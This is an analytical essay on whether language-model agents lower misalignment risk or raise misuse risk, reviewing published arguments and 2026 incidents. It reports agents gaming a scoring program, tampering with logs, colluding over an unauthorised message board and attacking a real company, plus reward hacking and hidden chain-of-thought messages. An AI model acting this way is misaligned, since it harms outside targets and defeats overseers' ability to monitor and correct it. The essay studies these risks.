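# Misuse Risk and Misalignment Risk in Comparing AI Paradigms

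## Paradigms, misalignment, misuse and proliferation defined

Writers on the dangers of advanced AI have focused on two risks. An AI system may escape human control and cause harm while pursuing goals that nobody gave it, or it may stay under control and cause harm because the person controlling it wants it to. Some analysts hold that building AI on top of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, reduces the first risk and increases the second. If they are right, whether such systems are safer than the alternatives depends on how large each risk is and how well people can guard against it.

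The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the reassuring half of this view in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They consider programs that repeatedly consult a language model and keep their goals in readable text. They argue that people can largely predict how such programs behave using everyday talk of beliefs and desires, and that building AI this way lowers the chance of catastrophe. Yum objected in 2024 that there is "a broader conflict between alignment risk and misuse risk". Kirk-Giannini replied that the original argument covered only catastrophes in which humans lose control of an AI. He and Goldstein had set malicious people aside, though they considered them a serious issue, so their conclusion, even if correct, does not show that building AI this way reduces misuse risk.

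### How a language model is made

An AI paradigm is a broad way of building AI, defined by what the system learns from, how developers train it and how it acts. The language-model paradigm starts from a network that learns to predict human text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the stages that follow.

Developers first collect and filter a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then use it to pre-train a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections with adjustable numerical strengths, called weights or parameters. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or part of a word. After "water boils at a hundred", for example, it should give a high probability to "degrees". When the prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right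 continuation more probable. This happens billions or trillions of times, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has no particular tendency to help anybody.

Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers may train it on chosen examples of good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score may reflect the preferences of human judges or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. With an automatic check, RL strengthens any behaviour that passes, whether or not a human would have done it that way. Bengio and colleagues report that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A model that began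 as a predictor of human text may therefore owe much of its skill to something other than imitation.

The last step is to let the model act by surrounding it with software, often called scaffolding, that supplies a memory and tools such as a web browser. The model receives a goal, writes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and writes its next step, and the loop runs until the task is finished or somebody stops it. A language agent is a system of this sort that uses a language model to plan and act, and keeps its goals, plans or observations in readable text. Older writing can use the term differently. For example, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) used it for systems that could only output text.

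Four other paradigms will serve for comparison.

- Game-trained RL agents learn by trial and error from scores in a game or simulated world, with little or no human text behind them.
- Brain-like learning systems would copy the way a human brain learns over a lifetime, including the built-in drives that steer it.
- Collections of narrow services would divide the work among many systems, each built for one task or a few similar ones, with no general agent in charge.
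- Predictors that do not act would answer questions or make forecasts and leave the acting to others; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a close relative, the use of non-agentic AI as a safer guardrail for agents, among its research priorities.

Some definitions of a paradigm are broader. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for handling AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled people, groups language models with the RL systems that mastered the board game Go in one "current paradigm". It does so because both rely on large-scale computation and data, learning and search, and steadily better algorithms. This grouping is sensible for a company that must prepare for whatever it builds next, but it obscures the difference relevant here, which is that language models start from human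 writing while the later Go programs learned purely by playing against themselves.

### Whose intentions count

Misalignment risk is the risk of harm from an AI pursuing ends that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people deliberately using AI for harmful ends. Both definitions depend on intent, and researchers disagree about whose intentions matter.

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and they leave open whether the humans are developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its "designers/users" want. But a developer may want a model to refuse questions about nerve gas while a user wants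 it to answer them, and the model cannot satisfy both. It therefore helps to name the alignment target, meaning the person or group whose goals an AI is made to serve. Even a perfectly aligned AI can be very dangerous if its target is, for example, a murderer.

The definitions of misuse differ in a similar way. Shah and colleagues define misuse as intentional harm by a user against the intent of the developer. This excludes a government that builds an AI to attack its neighbours and then uses it to do so, because the developer intended the attack. Bengio and colleagues require only that somebody intentionally uses the system to cause harm, so their definition includes this case. The wider definition is better for comparing paradigms, because the people who own a powerful AI may be among those most able to do harm with it.

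Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. A person can misuse a chatbot without gaining any uplift, for example by asking for a harmful recipe that any search engine would have found. Decisions should likewise be compared with a baseline, which is what would happen if the option under assessment were not taken. For a company considering whether to release a model, the baseline may be that attackers use a competitor's model.

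### The four-part division

Shah and colleagues divide the risks of AI into four areas.

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | An AI helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | An AI gives convincing answers that it "knows" to be wrong |
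| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | The world is complicated | An AI running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

A risk's category depends on which actor, if any, has bad intent. This distinction is useful in practice because different adversaries call for different defences. A developer can restrict access and watch for suspicious requests to defend against a bad user. If the AI itself is the adversary, the developer needs better oversight during training, and then safeguards like those a company uses against an employee it does not trust.

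The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on what an AI "knows", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They call a harm misaligned if it has an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor the AI could in principle predict because it is present in the system or its training. The AI need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a detector to find it in the network's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings the AI had no information about. Their example is a joke about death told to a user who happens to be at a funeral.

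By this test, a program that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned, even though it has not escaped control. The term covers behavior ranging from prejudice and flattery to deliberately disempowering people. The claim about language models concerns the most severe cases, and evidence about milder ones may not apply to them.

Shah and colleagues also stress that their areas overlap and leave gaps, so they are not a strict classification. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks slightly differently, by who bears the main responsibility for the harm, but has the same problem. It cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which fit no single category.

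### Three invented cases

If a user orders an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers and the agent complies, that is misuse under any definition. But if the developer had trained the agent to refuse such orders, the agent has knowingly caused harm against the developer's intent, which also fits the wording of Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment. Either of two rules classifies the case as misuse alone. One goes by who the adversary is, which here is the user. The other counts an end as misaligned only when neither the developer nor the user intended it, and here the user did.

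Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a company's nightly backups. The agent finds a password for another firm's server, breaks in and moves the work there. This is not misuse, because nobody told the agent to use that server or meant any harm. Whether it is misalignment or a mistake depends on what information the agent had, though the break-in would look the same from outside in either case. It is misalignment if the login page named the other firm, because the agent could then have recognised the intrusion, and a mistake if the company's own records wrongly listed the server as its property.

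*Astra* (2026) is a framework that classifies a risk by the stage at which it arises, the party responsible and whether it is intentional. The break-in fits this framework less neatly. The responsible party is clearly the AI system, but the framework's example of intentional harm is state-sponsored disinformation, and it is hard to say whether a break-in that a program selected and no human wanted also counts as intentional.

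Harm from a reckless goal is hard to classify as misuse or misalignment. Suppose an investor tells an agent to double her money by Friday and not to bother her with the details. The agent invents a report that a bank is failing, publishes it, profits as the bank's shares fall, and sets off a run on the bank. The investor would have forbidden this if the agent had asked.

She did not intend the harm, so this is not misuse in Shah and colleagues' sense. It is not a mistake either, because the agent made the report up itself and was not misled by anything outside it. That leaves misalignment, but the agent pursued exactly the goal she set, and only its means went against her wishes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes misuse as intentional harm and misalignment as something that happens despite good human intentions, and her intentions were neither malicious nor good.

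Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument gives a reason to classify the case as misuse. They note that a fully aligned AI would produce bad outcomes when serving people whose goals are "thoughtless or even malicious", and they treat this as a misuse risk that arises when alignment succeeds. That describes the investor's instruction quite well, but not the agent's choice of method, which a system fully aligned with her would have avoided.

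The classification is also hard to prove, because it depends on what the investor would have said if the agent had asked, and nobody can observe that. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, notes that a user's intent is often difficult to discern and may shift over time. "Don't bother me with the details" might have been careless, or it might have been a hint. If the investor faces prosecution, she has a strong reason to say she would have objected.

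It is probably most defensible to classify the fraud as misalignment, since no human chose it, and to treat her recklessness as a contributing cause. Listing the bank run under both misuse and misalignment would count it twice. The remedy for the misalignment is an agent that checks before taking drastic steps, and the remedy for the recklessness is some limit on what careless people can set in motion.

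### Why proliferation is not a third kind of harm

Proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to more people and organisations. It changes how many chances there are for misuse or misalignment to cause harm, but does no harm by itself.

A capability can spread by several routes. The most complete is open weights, where a developer publishes a model's learned parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds leaked or stolen weights and the spread of key algorithmic ideas. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a slower route, in which better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reproduce a given model, so more groups can afford to do it. Capabilities also spread through ordinary commercial access, but the developer can still refuse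 requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the service.

Wider access to a model raises the risk of misuse. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) observed that running a trained model costs far less than creating one, so far more people have the resources to misuse such a model than to build it. Ten million strangers very likely include at least one would-be attacker, whereas ten vetted customers may include none. Open weights also weaken safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This raises the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safety measures likely to be taken.

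Proliferation also multiplies the places where a misaligned system could run, many of them under operators less skilled or cautious than the original developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this could go wrong without malice. Further training on harmless data can accidentally erode a model's safety training. A flaw in a widely used base model also passes into the products built on it, and a fix reaches each product only if its developer chooses to install it.

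Tse and colleagues nevertheless leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they find no substantial evidence that it does so. That finding deserves only modest weight. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, develops open models itself. More importantly, Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, so there was little evidence that could have shown a difference between open and closed release. The multiplying effect is well supported for misuse and for accidental damage to safety training, but for loss of control it is still only inferred from the number of copies and the number of people running them.

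## Whether language models lower misalignment risk

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that language agents carry some risk of escaping control, but argue that developers can align them more easily than agents that learn their aims from a reward score alone. They first made this argument in 2023, when language agents were mostly demonstrations. Developers have since changed how they train the underlying models, and in July 2026 agents built on such models attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. Parts of the argument can now be checked against these developments.

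### Goals written in plain words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example of a language agent comes from Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a short biography in ordinary English that describes their job, relationships and goals. The program records the resident's observations as a list of sentences, then uses a language model to pick out the important ones, draw general conclusions and write a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day winning over his neighbours. Anyone could find the reason for his behaviour by reading his file.

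Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design eases three problems that researchers had found in agents trained on rewards. One is reward misspecification, where the score used to train an agent fails to capture what its designers want. A team that wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent raised the underside by flipping the brick over instead of stacking it. In a boat-racing game, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. With a language agent, the developer would write "put the red bricks on top of the blue ones" instead of defining a score. The model has learned enough about bricks and people from its training text to rule out flipping a brick over.

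Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is exactly right. During training, the agent learns a different goal that earns the same score, and the difference shows only when circumstances change. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect apples, dodge monsters, and pick up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was offered a red diagonal line or a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem, because nothing in its training had separated colour from shape. More varied training does not always help. Agents that were supposed to find cheese in a maze learned to head for the top right corner, where the cheese usually was, even though researchers sometimes put it elsewhere.

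The shield example worries people most. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that comes to value useful things for their own sake might also value power. A developer can simply tell a language agent that shields are only for protection, or that shape matters rather than colour.

The remaining problem is uninterpretability, which means that people often cannot explain in human terms why a neural network did what it did. A single artificial neuron may respond to both dogs and cars. When AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, made its 37th move in a famous match, live commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. A language agent's neurons are just as opaque, but its plan is written in English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that human neurons are also hard to interpret.

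This argument is attractive, but its proponents' own examples include one that should have made them more cautious. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, to give helpful answers to harmless questions, and it then also explained how to steal without getting caught. It had apparently learned to be helpful whether or not the answer did harm, which is goal misgeneralisation in a language model. They also describe an agent, trained on human approval, that learned to hold its arm between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. Writing a goal in English does not remove these problems, because they can also arise in training the model that reads the English. The advantage of language agents therefore depends a great deal on how developers train their underlying model.

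### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2021 estimate by Carlsmith, who broke the path to a misalignment catastrophe into a series of propositions. They use the last four, which assume that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. The probability of each proposition assumes that the earlier ones are true. In the more modest of their two numerical examples, they halve the first and third probabilities and cut the second by a quarter.

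| Proposition | Carlsmith | Cut | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI with an acceptably low chance of seeking power is much harder to build than similarly capable AGI without that safeguard | 0.40 | One half | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | One quarter | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | One half | 0.20 |
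| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | None | 0.95 |
| All four together | 0.10 | | 0.019 |

The first two cuts reflect how easily developers can state goals and limits in words. The third reflects how easily people, or simpler AI systems, could read an agent's plans and shut it down. Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives a risk of 1.9%, about a fifth of Carlsmith's 10%. Their bolder example divides the first and third probabilities by ten and the second by two, which lowers the risk to 0.05%, about one two-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure. Their stated conclusion, a roughly tenfold reduction, lies between these. They offer the numbers as illustrations, and the cuts already allow for the chance that developers build another kind of AI. Neither the figures nor the argument covers malicious use.

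Multiplying the cuts treats them as more independent than they are, because all three assume that the text in the agent's files governs what the agent does. A written goal helps only if the agent follows it, and a plot is easy to catch only if the agent writes it down. If the assumption is false, none of the cuts apply and the estimate returns to Carlsmith's 10%.

This limits how far the total can fall. Suppose there is an even chance that the assumption fails for the AI that people eventually build. The overall risk is then at least half of 10%, or 5%, even if the other half of cases carry no risk. To get down to 1%, a person who accepts Carlsmith's figures has to be at least 90% confident that the written goals will be the real ones. The tenfold figure therefore largely reflects confidence in that single assumption.

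### What a model learns from human writing

A second reason for hope is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values.

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord observed that the leading AI systems of a few years earlier were game-players that had no knowledge of human values, and that it was very unclear how anyone could teach them. Language models had since been trained on something like a trillion words, including a great deal of ethics and a vast amount of fiction, which mostly describes how people treat each other and how they are judged for it. Ord concluded that AI now had enough information about ethics and that the challenge was to make it care.

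An agent can easily understand what people value without caring about it. A good con artist, for example, understands exactly what his victims value. Training on human text should greatly reduce failures like the flipped Lego brick, where the agent had no idea what people meant, but it does much less to prevent failures where the agent understands the request and does something else.

Imitating people may also lead a system to care about some of the things people care about. Goldstein returned to this idea with Peter Salib in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that if a system gets its abilities by imitating people, its goals should end up roughly like people's. They point out that chatbots seem vaguely human in conversation, and that it is hard to picture one consuming the world to count paperclips more accurately,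 as in the old thought experiment. But people sometimes behave badly, and a system that imitates them may do so too. Ord recalls that Microsoft's 2023 search chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist and threatened to kill a researcher. He thinks it was simulating a character who makes threats, not actually seeking revenge. He is probably right, but if the chatbot had been able to act on its threats, it could have harmed the journalist either way.

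Human writing also doesn't cover every situation an agent might face. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent in charge of a deep-sea mining vessel, out of contact with its owners, that encounters an unknown, apparently intelligent life form that the mining is harming. They concede that the agent might keep mining, but reply that a human crew might do the same and that the agent would at least record its reasons in a form people could read later.

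Ord's other point was that language models are not agents by default. A model that only continues text has no goal to pursue in the world, so the classic story of an AI that outmanoeuvres humanity does not directly apply to it. He hoped that laboratories might use such non-agents to help make later agents safe, or that governments might outlaw advanced agents and allow other systems. He also expected that people would be able to make powerful agents out of language models, and they have. It takes little more than a loop, some tools and an instruction to keep going. Developers have built these agents around models that are not agents on their own, because customers would rather have their work done than read advice on how to do it.

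He added that systems that learn from human text might level off near human ability unless researchers found a new approach. Overall, he called the effects of the shift to language models "quite mixed".

### Readable steps or end-to-end training

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, made the most careful case for language agents. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he called them "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He meant agents built from parts that each do a task people can understand and pass on their results in a form people can read.

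Suppose two systems are equally good at organising conferences. One is an enormous network that its developers adjusted over thousands of practice conferences until the conferences went well. The other is a set of smaller models that separately list venues, compare prices and draft invitations. Christiano gives several reasons to prefer the second. A person would approve of every step given the goal, so developers don't need a measurable final score that the system could learn to game. Each model is also smaller, and Christiano thinks that the more complex the model developers optimise as a whole, the more likely it is to be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well during training while having different aims. People can also inspect what passes between the models and intervene.

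He thought it was safer to reach any given level of capability with more structure and weaker models than with a stronger model. He was less sure that speeding up work on language agents would be good overall, because success would also draw money into AI in general, but he tentatively guessed that it would be.

Readers disagreed with Christiano in the comments, and their objection has held up well. Elaborate task-splitting barely helped at the time, and Auto-GPT, the best-known attempt, did not really work. These readers argued that the quickest way to get a capable agent would be end-to-end RL, which trains the whole system at once in complicated environments. The result would still be called a language agent, but nobody would have designed its steps, and they would be hard to audit. Another reader mentioned Voyager, a Minecraft agent whose separately designed parts did improve its play.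 Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would improve performance only marginally.

Christiano and his critics were each partly right. Christiano had bet that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning before answering, and much of the extra computation that Bengio and colleagues credit for recent gains is used for this. But developers now use RL to train the reasoning itself, which is close to what his critics predicted. Although people can still read the steps, the steps no longer simply imitate a person's.

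### How heavy RL weakens the argument

An agent's goal-directed behavior can come from several sources. In Smallville, it comes from the scaffolding, which states a goal, prompts the model for a plan and feeds that plan back to it. People can read and change that goal. A model can also imitate a goal-directed character from its training data, as Microsoft's chatbot apparently did.

Fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's weights, is the more troubling source of misalignment risk. If developers keep whatever adjustments make an agent better at finishing tasks, they select for planning and persistence without specifying what goals the resulting system will pursue. Such an agent may still have a file of stated goals, which would reassure people who read it but have little effect on what the agent does.

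*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay written when OpenAI's o3 model was new, argues that a model trained only to predict human text is under little pressure to exceed human ability. Such a model is not trained to plan ahead, and its written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, is just more text of the kind that people produce. Once developers reward the model for solving hard problems, it benefits from planning ahead and no longer has a natural reason to level off at human ability, because the reward does not depend on resembling human text. The chain of thought also becomes less trustworthy, since training favours any text that leads to a correct answer, including text that looks like ordinary logic but carries information only the model can use.

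The essay makes an exception for light RL from human preferences, which mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows helpfully. It criticizes "open-ended" RL, which developers use to make models more capable. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics also seems less dangerous than rewarding results in the real world, as the essay's author and a critic agreed in the discussion below it.

A made-up example shows how all three of the old problems can return even when the goal in the file is correct throughout. A company trains a language agent to repair software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. The instruction, "fix the bug", is clear, but the agent can also earn the reward by making the tests easier to pass, so the reward is misspecified, as the Lego reward was. If getting round obstacles earns reward in thousands of such tasks, the agent may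 learn to get round obstacles generally, including ones that somebody put there on purpose, which is goal misgeneralisation. And if graders look only at the test results, nothing in the training rewards the agent for writing down honestly what it did.

Developers can avoid some of this by rewarding the process instead of the outcome. An overseer rates each proposed step before anyone carries it out, and the rating does not depend on whether the step later works. Christiano thought this kind of RL was about as safe as imitation, because the agent gains nothing from consequences that its overseer failed to foresee. The software company above could do this too, but it would have to pay for people or other models to judge thousands of individual steps, whereas the tests score the result automatically.

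Some commenters on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* reached the opposite conclusion. If AI is going to reach a certain level of ability anyway, they would rather it did so through a weaker model that reasons at length in readable text, even RL-trained text, than through a stronger model that does everything silently. They also thought developers could manage the problem of hidden messages in the reasoning, for example by having another program paraphrase the text from time to time, which would scramble any private code. The author replied that nobody should take the level of ability as given, because the priority is to avoid reaching a dangerous level at all, and RL gets there faster.

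The essay and the commenters were answering different questions. The commenters are probably right about which of two equally capable systems is easier to supervise. That question is the one that matters for comparing paradigms, so language agents keep some of their advantage even after heavy RL. The essay is right that developers have not held capability fixed.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw part of this. They wrote that if language agents did worse than RL agents, developers would have a reason to invest in RL, and they suggested confining RL to narrow modules inside an agent that otherwise planned in words. Developers instead applied RL to the language model itself, which does the planning.

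That also undercuts their reply to another worry, that the model inside an agent might develop goals of its own. They said the model has no incentive to mislead anybody because it gets no sign that its outputs are driving an agent, and that it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in a memory that people can read. This fits Smallville, where GPT-3.5 answered isolated questions, but not a model trained to call a tool, look at the result and carry on until the job is done. Such a model gets evidence at every step that its outputs have effects.

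By 2025 Goldstein, one of the two people who made the original argument, had come to think that further training could weaken its main support. Salib and Goldstein compare the training of reasoning models to that of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned to play board games in ways people often find incomprehensible. They write that if imitation pushed the first language models towards human-like behaviour, reasoning models "may swerve back in the other direction".

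### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill when they began a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

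About 1,200 agents were involved, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to isolate it from the others. They communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt's summary reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with the logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* cites the report as saying that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. As far as the investigators could reconstruct, their motive was to find out how the scoring program worked.

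This looks a lot like the boat in the lagoon, since the people who set the test wanted to measure hacking skill but the agents pursued the score. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had written that stating goals in words "effectively eliminates" worries about misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals, but it did not do so for these agents. Christiano had thought that language agents might become as useful as people before any serious gaming of rewards appeared. It is debatable whether the agents of 2026 were that useful, but their gaming was serious. However, he had been describing agents made of small, readable parts, and these agents probably weren't built that way.

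The attack fits the definition of misalignment better than that of a mistake, because no developer or user wanted it and at least some of the agents had enough information to see that it was wrong. *Brief independent investigation* quotes one agent that called another's activity malicious and declined to take part.

But the agents were reading one another's messages, so their choices were not independent, and it would be wrong to treat 700 out of 1,200 as a 58% chance that an agent of this kind will join an attack. It may be better to count the incident as one failure that spread.

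The incident is mixed evidence for the value of readable reasoning. Three people pieced together a plausible motive in six days, which would be very hard to do for a game-playing network with no language. But the attack had already gone on for days. One of the largest cuts in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's bolder example is for the ease of detecting and disabling a misbehaving agent, and reading its text afterwards does not disable it. The written record was not entirely reliable either, since 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze.

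The investigation was also limited by time, with only six days for 70,000 messages. Some readers complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms of access, although Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions beyond those they note. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

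A second incident followed within weeks at a government laboratory, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts at cyber-security challenges using several models. In 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

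Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI was testing seven models and had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber-safety filters. The agents therefore did not break out of anything, but they used their access in ways their task did not allow. Some contacted real people with malicious files, and some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could use. The filters exist mainly to stop people from misusing the models, but they might have blocked some of these actions too, so 8% is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. The agents' attempts also failed, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

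The same paper says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model thought its targets were part of the exercise, it misunderstood its surroundings, which is a reason to build better tests. If it knew they were real and carried on, it is misaligned, and better tests would reveal the problem but not fix it. Scientific American reports that AISI considered the worst Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example yet of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

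One model, Mythos 5, accounted for nearly all of the actions. If it also had most of the 122 runs, this is weak evidence that it differs from the other models. But if the gap reflects a real difference between models, then how a company trains a language model may matter about as much as whether the AI is a language model at all.

It is still unclear whether RL caused any of this. RL is the obvious candidate, since training on outcomes rewards persistence and clever ways round obstacles. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's list of questions for investigators included whether such misbehaviour can be traced to specific RL training runs. Answering that would require deep access to a developer's training records, and a full investigation could take weeks or months.

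### The missing comparison system

All of these incidents involve language agents, so they are limited evidence for choosing between paradigms. Showing that language models make misalignment more or less likely would require giving the same task and the same access to an equally capable agent built in some other way, and neither case included such an agent. Counting incidents would make any paradigm that nobody uses for such work look perfectly safe. A Go program, for example, has never attacked a company, but only because it can do nothing except play Go.

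The older evidence has the opposite weakness. The Lego brick, boat and shield examples all come from small simulated worlds, and people remember them because the agents went wrong. They show that reward-trained agents can fail in certain ways, but not how often they fail or how an agent of that kind would behave if it were as capable as Mythos 5.

Researchers could test the role of RL without leaving the language-model paradigm. They could take one base model, train one copy lightly on human preferences and another heavily on outcomes, and count each copy's unsanctioned actions on the same test. The heavily trained copy would probably be more capable, and that alone might lead it to do more harm. To correct for that, they could give the other copy better tools and more scaffolding until the two performed equally well. This would come close to a direct test of Christiano's claim. Neither the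 METR investigation nor AISI's test was designed to make this comparison.

Until someone runs such a comparison, a weaker form of the original argument is probably the most defensible position. A language agent starts with far more knowledge of what people want than a game-trained agent does, and it usually leaves a record that investigators can use. The incidents of 2026 do not cancel these advantages. But a tenfold reduction in misalignment risk requires about 90% confidence that an agent's written goals are the ones it acts on, and after July 2026 that confidence is very hard to defend for agents trained by current methods.

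## The argument that easier alignment makes misuse easier

If language agents are easier to align than other AI, they are easier to align for everybody, including people who want to do harm. Yum uses this point to object to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024). He grants that language agents may well make alignment easier, but argues that this would help rogue states, terrorists and criminals build AI that serves their own ends. He also thinks that language agents will probably do more harm than good overall, and Kirk-Giannini's reply addresses this last claim.

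### The premises

Yum calls his case the Argument from Easy Alignment. It has three premises.

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions.
2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI with intentions that are likely to harm humanity.
3. If so, they make it more likely that somebody develops such harmful AI, which makes it probable that the strategy of relying on language agents does humanity more harm than good.

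If all three are true, harmful AI becomes more likely and language agents are probably bad for humanity on balance.

Yum takes his first premise from the people he is criticising, who could hardly deny it without giving up their own case. That makes it useful in a debate with them, but it is less certain for everybody else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not doing what their developers wanted, and a criminal using similar agents might find that they strayed from his goals too. This may not matter much to him, since a fraudster can make money with an agent that botches half its emails, whereas a hospital needs one that almost never goes wrong. As a fallback, Yum argues that belief alone may increase misuse, because people who think aligning AI has become easy may attempt attacks they would otherwise have given up on.

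The second premise looks close to obvious, since anyone who can give an AI any goal can give it a bad one. Yum's example is a person who wants to mislead the public and has a language agent write millions of fake news articles that all push the same belief. He words the premise to cover not only villains but also teenagers making mischief, drunk people giving reckless orders, and a well-meaning person who builds an AI to support a political party without realising that malicious people run it.

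This premise holds best for whoever trains the model. A user who only types instructions has to get past the refusals the developer trained into the model, and advances in alignment may make that harder.

### Two claims in the third premise

The third premise contains two claims, that language agents make it more likely that somebody builds harmful AI and that they probably do more harm than good. Early in the article, Yum calls only the first his "official claim" and notes that it does not imply an overall negative effect. In the numbered argument, however, he treats the first claim as if it were enough to establish the second.

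He supports the claim about likelihood by pointing to incentives. Armies want autonomous weapons, some governments want to control their populations, and criminal organisations want to exploit legal loopholes. People who feel threatened may also build dangerous systems to defend themselves, which could intensify an arms race such as the one between China and the United States. An AI that does what its user wants is more useful, so dangerous people have more reason to acquire one. These are sensible grounds for expecting some increase in harmful AI, though they don't show how large it would be.

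The claim about overall harm needs separate support. Mobile phones made it easier to run scams and to set off bombs from a distance, but it doesn't follow that phones did more harm than good. Yum would have to show that the extra harm from misuse outweighs the extra benefits, including any reduction in the risk that AI escapes human control.

He does explain why misuse could be grave. AI systems have quickly become powerful, and people increasingly depend on them. For example, a criminal might design or hack an AI companion to extract private information from people who trust it. But an account of how bad misuse could be doesn't establish how beneficial language agents would be.

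Yum adds that even people with no opinion on the overall balance should worry, because uncertainty about where AI is heading gave rise to AI ethics. That is reasonable, but the same uncertainty is also a reason to worry about doing without language agents, if the alternative is AI that is harder to align.

### Four objections that Yum answers

Yum doubts that letting only responsible people use language agents would prevent misuse for long. New algorithms are hard to keep secret, hackers often steal source code, and malicious insiders already have access. Screening users is also unreliable, because malicious people can act responsibly until they get clearance, and honest people make mistakes or believe lies. For example, a vetted group might build an agent for clients who only look legitimate.

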